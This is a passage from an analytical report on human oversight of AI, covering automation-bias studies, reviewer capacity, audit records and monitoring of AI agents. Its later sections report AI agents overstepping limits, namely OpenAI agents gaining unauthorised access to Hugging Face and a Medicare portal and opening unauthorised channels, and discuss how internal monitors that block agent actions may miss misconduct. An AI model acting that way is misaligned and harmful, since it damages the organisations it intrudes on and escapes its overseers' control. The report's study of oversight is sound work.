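A reviewer who can override an AI system can correct its mistakes, but can also overturn correct decisions. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. A careful reviewer catches 80% and wrongly overturns 1%.

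| | No review | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 0 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Total errors | 50 | 49 | 19.5 |
| Overrides | 0 | 39 | 49.5 |

The hurried reviewer spends her day checking 1,000 decisions and reduces the total number of errors by one, while the careful reviewer reduces it by about 30. But both override between 4% and 5% of the outputs, so an inspector who only counted overrides could hardly tell them apart.

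Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, *c* must be more than 19 times *w*. The hurried reviewer's *c* is 20 times her *w*, so her review only slightly reduces the number of errors.

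A more accurate AI system makes this condition harder to meet. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, *c* must be more than 99 times *w*, but the careful reviewer's *c* is only 80 times her *w*. In 1,000 cases, she would leave 2 of the system's 10 errors and add about 10 of her own, raising the total from 10 to about 12. As the system improves, a deployer has to make its reviewers more selective about overriding, or limit them to cases where they have information that the system lacks.

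Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search images for particular objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in a training session full of mistakes may catch a far smaller share in a normal week.

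Simply counting errors can understate the value of review because it gives every error equal weight. Suppose all 1,000 outputs recommend dismissing a worker. The hurried reviewer then saves 20 people from wrongful dismissal, while 19 people whom the employer had good grounds to dismiss keep their jobs. Many legislators would call that a clear improvement. A drafter should therefore decide which errors matter most before judging whether oversight works.

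### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when it is wrong. In a randomised crossover study, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans of 200 knees. Each clinician made diagnoses both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help.

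That figure is a share of the errors clinicians made with AI, not of all their diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, so errors due to automation bias came to about 1.6% of diagnoses. The AI prevented many more errors than it caused. The experiment took place in a laboratory and covered a single injury, so it can't show how clinicians behave on a busy ward, but it is good evidence that reviewers miss some errors they could have avoided without the AI.

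Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a mammography experiment, which the Radiological Society of North America covered in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the radiologists' trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

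| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 later mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones about 71%. Accepting every AI suggestion would have produced 70%, so in this experiment only the most experienced radiologists improved on the AI, by about one percentage point.

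The figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made 30% of the later ones wrong, a rate that few hospitals would tolerate. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. But the difference between experience levels is large enough to matter for staffing. It suggests that assigning junior employees to check AI would save money but reduce accuracy.

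Looking for more evidence doesn't always help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether members of the public could evaluate answers from GPT-4 when they knew that it was usually but not always right. The first study recruited 192 people online and gave them difficult questions, each with two possible answers, on which the model was right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, but half first had to read its arguments for both answers.

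Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave them no overall advantage. In the second study, people researched the model's longer answers online, some with guidance from the model. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in its answers, even the incorrect ones. Confirmation bias may lead someone who starts from the AI's conclusion to search mainly for evidence that supports it.

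The participants were not experts in the subjects, so they resemble office workers checking unfamiliar files more than specialists working in their own field. The model dates from 2023, and newer models could make the problem better or worse because they are wrong less often but can produce more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

Expertise helps mainly when it gives the reviewer knowledge that the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that such knowledge had probably contributed to them. They also describe Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

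### Remedies for automation bias

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's output, so that they have their own judgment to compare with it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar techniques on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The techniques reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and those who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited most. A hospital that introduced such a design might therefore meet resistance from the staff who needed it most.

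Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes nearly as long as deciding without AI, so a deployer that used this approach in every case would lose most of the time it hoped to save. It makes more sense for serious decisions or a random share of routine ones.

Another approach is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated from their knee data that withholding such diagnoses would reduce automation bias by about 42%. The estimate assumes that the deployer can predict where the AI is unreliable. That may be possible for known weaknesses, such as blurred images, but not for new types of error.

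*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a nudge, a small change to how people make a choice that leaves all the options open. The nudge was meant to make doctors scrutinise a language model's recommendations more closely when these were less accurate. The 72 doctors, all of whom had received AI training, each assessed six written cases. Trials like this can test a remedy quickly and cheaply, but six cases are too few to show whether people still respond to a warning they have seen a thousand times. Deployers should therefore test any such remedy again after several months of use.

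### Review capacity

All these experiments gave people a manageable number of cases. But AI makes it easier to produce more output, and the deployer may not hire more reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers each have six hours a day to check files, or 3,600 minutes in total. If the office produces 600 files a day, they have six minutes for each. That falls to three minutes if AI doubles the output to 1,200.

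If that loss of time makes careful reviewers hurry, the number of errors they leave rises from about 12 a day to about 59, at the rates used earlier. Errors increase about fivefold while output doubles, even if the reviewers keep all their authority.

Software companies offer some of the best evidence, because they record who reviews what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

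The company met its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Pull requests had increased 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
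| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the additional work ended in approvals that left no evidence of scrutiny, though a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. The company-wide review figures from He and colleagues are trends, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

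Defenders of automation can point out that code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and the gradual buildup of hard-to-maintain code. Some of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary.

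That conclusion would be risky in a welfare office. Software teams can test a change automatically before releasing it and reverse it if it fails. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, the applicant may go hungry before anyone corrects the decision, or may never appeal.

Studies of open-source software give mixed support for the trend. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the code got these pull requests approved faster than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use received a human review, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted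 by contributor, so a few very prolific people may explain it. If so, a limit on unreviewed output per person would be more useful than a rule for everyone.

Many organisations hope to close the gap by letting AI review AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, 79% of whom used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. It found no evidence that AI review eliminates the volume problem. The interviews suggest that heavy review loads lead people to adopt AI reviewers, so the link between heavy loads and AI reviewers doesn't show that the reviewers cause the difficulty.

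AI review can find errors that a tired person would miss. But preserving human agency also depends on who sets the AI reviewer's criteria and whether anyone can tell when it fails. Two systems built on the same model may miss the same errors, so a second review from the same supplier adds less protection than it appears to.

### From evidence to design requirements

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework developed from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To detect a problem, overseers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, they must be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

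The framework is a set of conditions and a template for documenting them. Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities. They didn't test whether organisations that use it make fewer errors. Together with the experiments, the framework still gives drafters a good basis for more specific requirements.

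**Authority.** To keep agreement from always being the easier choice, the deployer can ask reviewers to briefly explain approvals as well as overrides, either in every case or in a random sample. It should also remove targets that reward quick acceptance. A reviewer who sees the same fault in ten files needs a way to get the whole system suspended, because correcting those ten outputs doesn't fix the cause. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for suspending the system, so the deployer has to tell the reviewer whom to contact and how quickly that person must respond.

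Review time is the easiest condition to write into a rule. Before launch, the deployer can test how long a competent person needs to find typical errors. It can then calculate how many reviewers it needs by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes per case and dividing by the minutes each reviewer has available. The rule should also require the deployer to hire more people or slow the system down when volume exceeds capacity. Otherwise, the deployer will probably just shorten the reviews.

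Staff can meet a fixed minimum review time, such as six minutes per file, by leaving the file open without reading it. Fixed minimums also waste time on easy cases. An average review time across a mixed set of files, combined with an accuracy test, is harder to evade than a timer on each file.

**Training.** General warnings about automation bias are unlikely to be enough. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues knew the model was sometimes wrong but still had trouble recognising when. Training should show reviewers real examples of the system's errors and let them practise finding them. Like the doctors discussed in the previous section, reviewers also need regular cases without AI so that they can form their own judgments.

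A reviewer needs independent information to find mistakes in the data. Suppose 30 of a system's 50 errors come from false entries in the records and 20 from faulty reasoning about correct entries. A reviewer who sees only those records can catch at most the 20 reasoning errors, or 40% of the total, however skilled she is. To catch the rest, she has to check the records against another source, for instance by phoning the applicant. An amendment to SB 947 could require this kind of check.

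Reviewing every case is often a poor use of limited time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues describe workshops in which small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 answers from student tests, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and recorded participants' experiences rather than error rates, but the error calculation also supports selective review.

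Assume that a reviewer can check 1,000 cases in a hurry or 500 carefully, with the same rates as before.

| Method | Errors that remain out of 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Hurried review of all cases | 49 |
| Careful review of a random half | about 35 |
| Careful review of the half that contains 80% of the errors | about 23 |
| Careful review of all cases, with twice the staff | about 20 |

With these numbers, carefully reviewing a well-chosen half of the cases is almost as good as doubling the staff. But choosing well requires knowing where errors are likely, so the deployer should also review some cases at random, which can reveal unexpected faults. Sampling is unsuitable for decisions that the law reserves for a person. A worker facing dismissal, for example, needs someone to consider her own case.

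**Seeded test errors** are deliberate mistakes that the deployer hides among real cases to measure how many its reviewers catch. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. Seeding also makes errors more frequent, which may keep reviewers more alert.

Small tests give unreliable results. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the true rate probably lies between about 50% and 70%. With only 20 seeded errors, the range would be about 40 percentage points wide. Reliably distinguishing a 1% rate of wrong overrides from a 2% rate would take a few thousand correct outputs, because the difference is so small. Most offices will have to pool results across reviewers instead of grading each person.

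A deployer could also cheat by planting obvious errors, so someone outside the department that runs the system should create them from past failures. Staff must remove each planted case before it affects a real person.

### Blame and institutional oversight

Oversight can also protect the company instead of the public. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. When the system fails, the blame falls on the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

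In 2018 an Uber test car operating in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but US accident investigators also criticised the company for assessing risks inadequately and doing too little to keep drivers from becoming complacent during automated driving. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

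Vasquez was at fault, since she could have watched the road. But the case shows that a law can punish an individual lapse without correcting the conditions that made it likely. People are bad at passive monitoring over long periods, and the company chose an arrangement that required it.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, which should make it harder for a company to blame its reviewer alone. Other laws and the employer's disciplinary rules may still apply to the reviewer. Drafters can protect reviewers further by making the deployer responsible for errors that a reviewer had no reasonable chance of catching. The deployer would then have to produce its records of caseloads, time per case and the information reviewers saw. Reviewers would remain responsible for ignoring clear warnings.

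Some critics conclude that laws should stop relying on individual reviewers. The legal scholar Ben Green made the best-known case for this in 2022, before the EU adopted the AI Act. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they expected people to perform tasks that research suggested they couldn't do. In his view, such policies made flawed algorithms look legitimate. He proposed that a public agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

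Green's criticism has held up well against later experiments, although the knee study shows that a person with AI can do much better than a person alone. His remedy moves part of the oversight from individuals to institutions. The framework by Gaube and colleagues does the same by adding people who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties.

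Institutions can detect problems that aren't visible in a single file. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 4% of applicants from one region and 8% from another. A caseworker who reads 20 files a day will probably never notice. An office that rechecks a random sample of 2,000 applications from each region would expect to find about 80 wrongful refusals in one and 160 in the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The office can then correct the system for everyone.

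Institutional oversight can also fail. It often detects harm only after many people have suffered it, so it can't replace a human decision before an irreversible act. It can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody acts. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found this risk even with two formally designated overseers. And the institution may benefit from ignoring problems. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure of success captured the increase in merged changes but not the decline in human review.

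Financial liability could give institutions a stronger reason to pay attention. Bauer examines contracts in which a provider promises working human backup and must pay if the AI fails and nobody rescues the result. His mathematical model suggests that such a promise is informative only if the payment is large enough and courts will enforce it. He knows of no court that has recognised an interest in maintaining human capability as grounds for enforcing a larger payment, so this is an untested proposal.

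Some systems may be too fast or complex for anyone to oversee in real time. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for groups of interacting AI agents, such as the ones that attacked other computers in July 2026. An institution can still restrict what the agents may access, require human approval for a few dangerous actions and test these limits before launch. If it can't show that the controls work, it should not let the agents make consequential decisions, and a law could require it to show this before using them.

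## Checking who decides once a system is in use

A deployer can pass every test before launch and still lose control of its decisions a year later. Caseloads grow, experienced reviewers leave, and the remaining staff learn that the system is usually right. To find out whether people still decide, a regulator or employer has to look at daily use, where the correct answer is unknown in most cases.

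### Four measures of human control

An organisation that uses AI to process cases can collect four kinds of evidence fairly cheaply.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A reviewer who never departs from the system | Whether her overrides are right, and what she would have decided alone |
| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slower reviewer was paying attention |
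| Successful appeals | Errors that the affected people noticed and contested | Errors in cases that nobody appealed |
| Performance without the AI | Whether staff could take over | Whether they have the authority to do so |

Override rates are the easiest measure to misread. The previous section's calculation showed that a careful reviewer and a hurried one can override a system almost equally often. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped checking its decisions.

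An employer can learn more by having the reviewer decide a random sample of cases before she sees the AI's output. Suppose she agrees with the system in 80% of those cases, but in 95% when she sees its output first. The output then seems to move her to the system's answer in about 15 cases out of 100. Someone else can recheck cases where she and the system disagreed to see whether the system is correcting her mistakes or causing new ones. Reviewers may take more care when they know that someone is checking, so the sample probably makes them look more careful than they usually are.

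Time records are stronger evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A manager who approves a 20-page dismissal file in 30 seconds didn't read it, but a long time proves little, since staff can leave a file open unread. Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time between cases. A reviewer who approves 90 files in ten seconds each and spends 28.5 minutes on each of ten others averages three minutes per file. That may be a sensible use of her time if the ten were the difficult ones, so an inspector needs the time for each case and some idea of its difficulty.

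Appeal figures depend heavily on how easy it is to appeal. Suppose two welfare offices each refuse 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. One has a simple form, and 300 people appeal, including 60 who were wrongly refused. The other has a long form, and only 30 people appeal, including 15 who were wrongly refused. If all the wrongly refused people who appeal win, and no one else does, the success rates are 20% and 50%. The second office has fewer successful appeals but a higher success rate, and neither figure shows that both offices made 100 errors. To estimate how many errors remain, someone independent has to reassess a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

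To tell whether staff have become worse at working without the AI, a deployer needs a baseline from before the system arrived. The Polish colonoscopy study could detect a decline only because the centres had records from before they introduced AI. A deployer that doesn't measure its staff before launch can't create that baseline later, especially once it has hired people who never did the work unaided.

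### Signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations

These measures don't work for private use of chatbots, where no employer assigns a reviewer and there is no official decision to appeal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for such harm, in three forms:

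- *Reality distortion potential*: the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming her suspicion that intelligence services are following her.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user leaves decisions that involve her values to the AI, for example by asking it to script every message to her partner.

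One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases of each form occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. People use AI so much that even a low rate produces many cases. The right-hand column below is based on 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration.

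| Finding | Share of conversations | Cases a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A rate of exactly one in 1,000, for comparison | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user took an action that conflicted with her values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

These are counts of conversations, and one person may account for many of them. The assumed volume is meant to represent a very large chatbot, but the rates come from Claude, and users of another product may behave differently.

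Rates differ widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers, so a regulator should ask for separate figures by subject.

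The potential for harm does not always lead to actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it with a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient knows about her illness. The doctor could mislead her, but most patients who follow medical advice lose nothing. The researchers counted actual harm only when the same conversation showed signs of it, such as when a user who had sent the AI's message wrote that "it wasn't me". Their count leaves out people who regretted a decision later or never realised that they had been misled, so they consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound.

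Errors by the rating model could instead make the figures too high. In a million conversations, a rate of 0.076% means 760 severe cases. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 500 of the 760 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues checked its ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one severity level. That check counts a moderate case rated as severe as a match, so it can't rule out this many false alarms, and they warn against treating the rates as precise. The study's evidence that these patterns exist, and that they are more common in personal matters, is much stronger than its evidence for their exact rates.

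To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

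The sample may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are affected, and another 400 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves those complaints and nothing else changes, the affected share rises from 5% to 6.25%, although nobody has given up more control. Users may also have come to trust Claude with more personal problems. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so the rise justifies further measurement but is weak evidence that AI is making people more dependent.

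Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general, for all three forms. Approval was below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that weren't theirs, often with regret. It stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Regulators therefore shouldn't accept user satisfaction as a measure of whether people remain in control.

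High approval could also affect training, since companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 artificial prompts with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither clearly increased nor reduced the share of disempowering ones. The result suggests that ordinary training doesn't correct the problem, but it doesn't show that training makes it worse.

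Anthropic had a large part in this study of its own product and would benefit from a low figure. Two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked there, the conversations came from its service, and its models rated them. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, are from outside the company and had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had reason to take the danger seriously. The paper contains results that embarrass Anthropic, and its classification prompts are public. Another company could apply the prompts to its own chatbot, but outsiders can't check the original ratings without the conversations.

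Independent data exist on a much smaller scale. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes the AI Observatory, which combines seven datasets of conversations whose users agreed to share them. The project found that Anthropic's filter for selecting work-related conversations would remove 48% of these conversations, and disproportionately the personal and sensitive ones. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates in those subjects. But the Observatory has only 24,521 conversations, so at a rate of 0.076%, about 19 would be severe cases, too few to reveal a trend or compare companies.

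Both projects study individuals' own choices, so a regulator can't use them to learn whether a caseworker can overrule her software or whether the public still controls its institutions.

### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

AI companies also delegate work to their own models, including the work of building the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

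- At AL3, the AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, it "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, it works autonomously, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and Anthropic reported no AL5 work in any area it measured.

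AL4 work is supervised by definition, so the company can report both that AI leads a quarter of its research and that people supervise all of it. The label doesn't measure how well they supervise. One researcher might check each step of a single experiment while another glances at the results of 30. Both could be supervising AL4 work, although the second has far less control.

Anthropic also rated itself, drawing on internal records such as workplace messages on Slack. According to its post on the index, its own models made the ratings. These may be reasonable, but an outsider would have to rate a sample of the same tasks to find out. The increase from February to August is probably more reliable than the level in either month, since a consistent bias would affect both. This assumes that employees described their work in the same way each time.

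Override rates are hard to interpret, as monitoring figures from Anthropic show. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system examined the agents' activity afterwards and flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person.

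A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents almost always behave well, or that the monitor misses most misconduct. The rate would also fall if the agents took more trivial actions. The 50 cases indicate that machines do most of the sorting, though researchers also supervise agents directly. Anthropic could make the figures more informative by publishing how many planted violations each system catches.

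METR, an outside group that also tracks time horizons, has since checked some of this, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

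METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays that AI mostly assists the researchers instead of replacing them, but that there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. AI's current assisting role supports Anthropic's claim of continued supervision, but METR learned of it partly from Anthropic's own staff. METR also treated the employees' estimates of their productivity, which reached 12 times the normal rate in informal polls, as very weak evidence.

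The public can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

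That is a reasonable argument against publishing a technical explanation, but a less convincing one against publishing the conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that it had plausibly exceeded that factor. Readers of the public version would therefore have been more confident than Anthropic was that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

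### How long two incidents went undetected

People cannot override or stop an agent if they haven't noticed what it is doing. The time between an agent's unauthorised action and its discovery is therefore another measure of human control, and it can be calculated for two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reached the company's main systems on 11 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was also affected, and realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

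In the other incident, an OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the later dates from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review past training and tests. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and staff read the message the next day. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal Medicare information.

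| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 July | 18 June |
| The affected organisation noticed | By 13 July | Only through OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI discovered its agents' role | 20 July, after 9 days | Mid-August, after about 58 days |
| OpenAI informed the affected organisation | By 21 July | 10 September, after 84 days |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September, after 97 days |

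About two-thirds of the 84 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI discovered the access, and the rest passed while it investigated. The company said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia then took four days after reading the email to inform the country's cyber security agency, which it did on 15 September.

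The measured delay also depends on the starting date. For the Hugging Face case, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites OpenAI's account that its agents first opened unauthorised channels in May and that it didn't detect this until mid-July. Measured from May, the delay is between six and eleven weeks instead of nine days. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that there had been signals. A company can therefore record an alert long before anyone understands it, so an investigator needs to know when each happened.

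Assessing the incident afterwards, OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have recognised it as unsafe. If so, better detection was already available, and the company could have shortened the delay by applying it to internal tests.

Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and they may make detection look faster than it is, because undiscovered incidents aren't counted. More incidents have since come to light. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, identified attempted breaches from May that OpenAI had not disclosed. It also mentions an attack by OpenAI's models on the coding service RubyGems earlier in the year, which became public only in September.

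Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own role in it, whereas in Australia the developer, not the government, noticed the access. A reporting duty that applied only to developers, or only to the organisations they affect, would have covered only one of these discoveries. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that the Australian government has set up a task force, which will also examine why government systems failed to detect the access.

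### Records that a law would have to require

Most of the evidence in this section is public because a company chose to publish it or an outsider happened to find it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes public knowledge of automated AI research as depending almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to fill this gap, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. If most of a laboratory's budget moved from salaries to computing power, that would be a sign of automation, and detecting it wouldn't depend on a model's rating of Slack messages.

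A law that let outsiders repeat the checks in this section would have to require roughly the following records.

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| Do reviewers influence decisions? | For each case, the AI's output and version, the final decision, the time spent and the reasons for any override; for a random sample, the reviewer's judgment before she saw the output |
| Do affected people get errors corrected? | The number of adverse decisions, appeals and successful appeals, and the results of rechecking a random sample of unappealed cases |
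| Could staff manage without the AI? | Test results from before launch and at regular intervals afterwards |
| Do chatbot users give up control? | Rates by subject and severity, the filters applied, and the error rate of whoever or whatever did the rating |
| How much AI research do people still direct? | The share of work at each level, the rating method, and a sample of tasks for outsiders to rate again |
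| How quickly do people discover an agent's misconduct? | The dates of the first unauthorised action, first alert, discovery, notice to those affected and notice to the regulator |

The law also has to set how long companies keep these records. Sharma and colleagues had to study their trend in feedback data because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. OpenAI found the Medicare access after about 58 days, and probably couldn't have if it had deleted its logs after 30. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers' logs would cover a delay like that, but it is too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill or authority. Keeping every conversation for years would create a privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for months, and then only totals and a small random sample with names removed.

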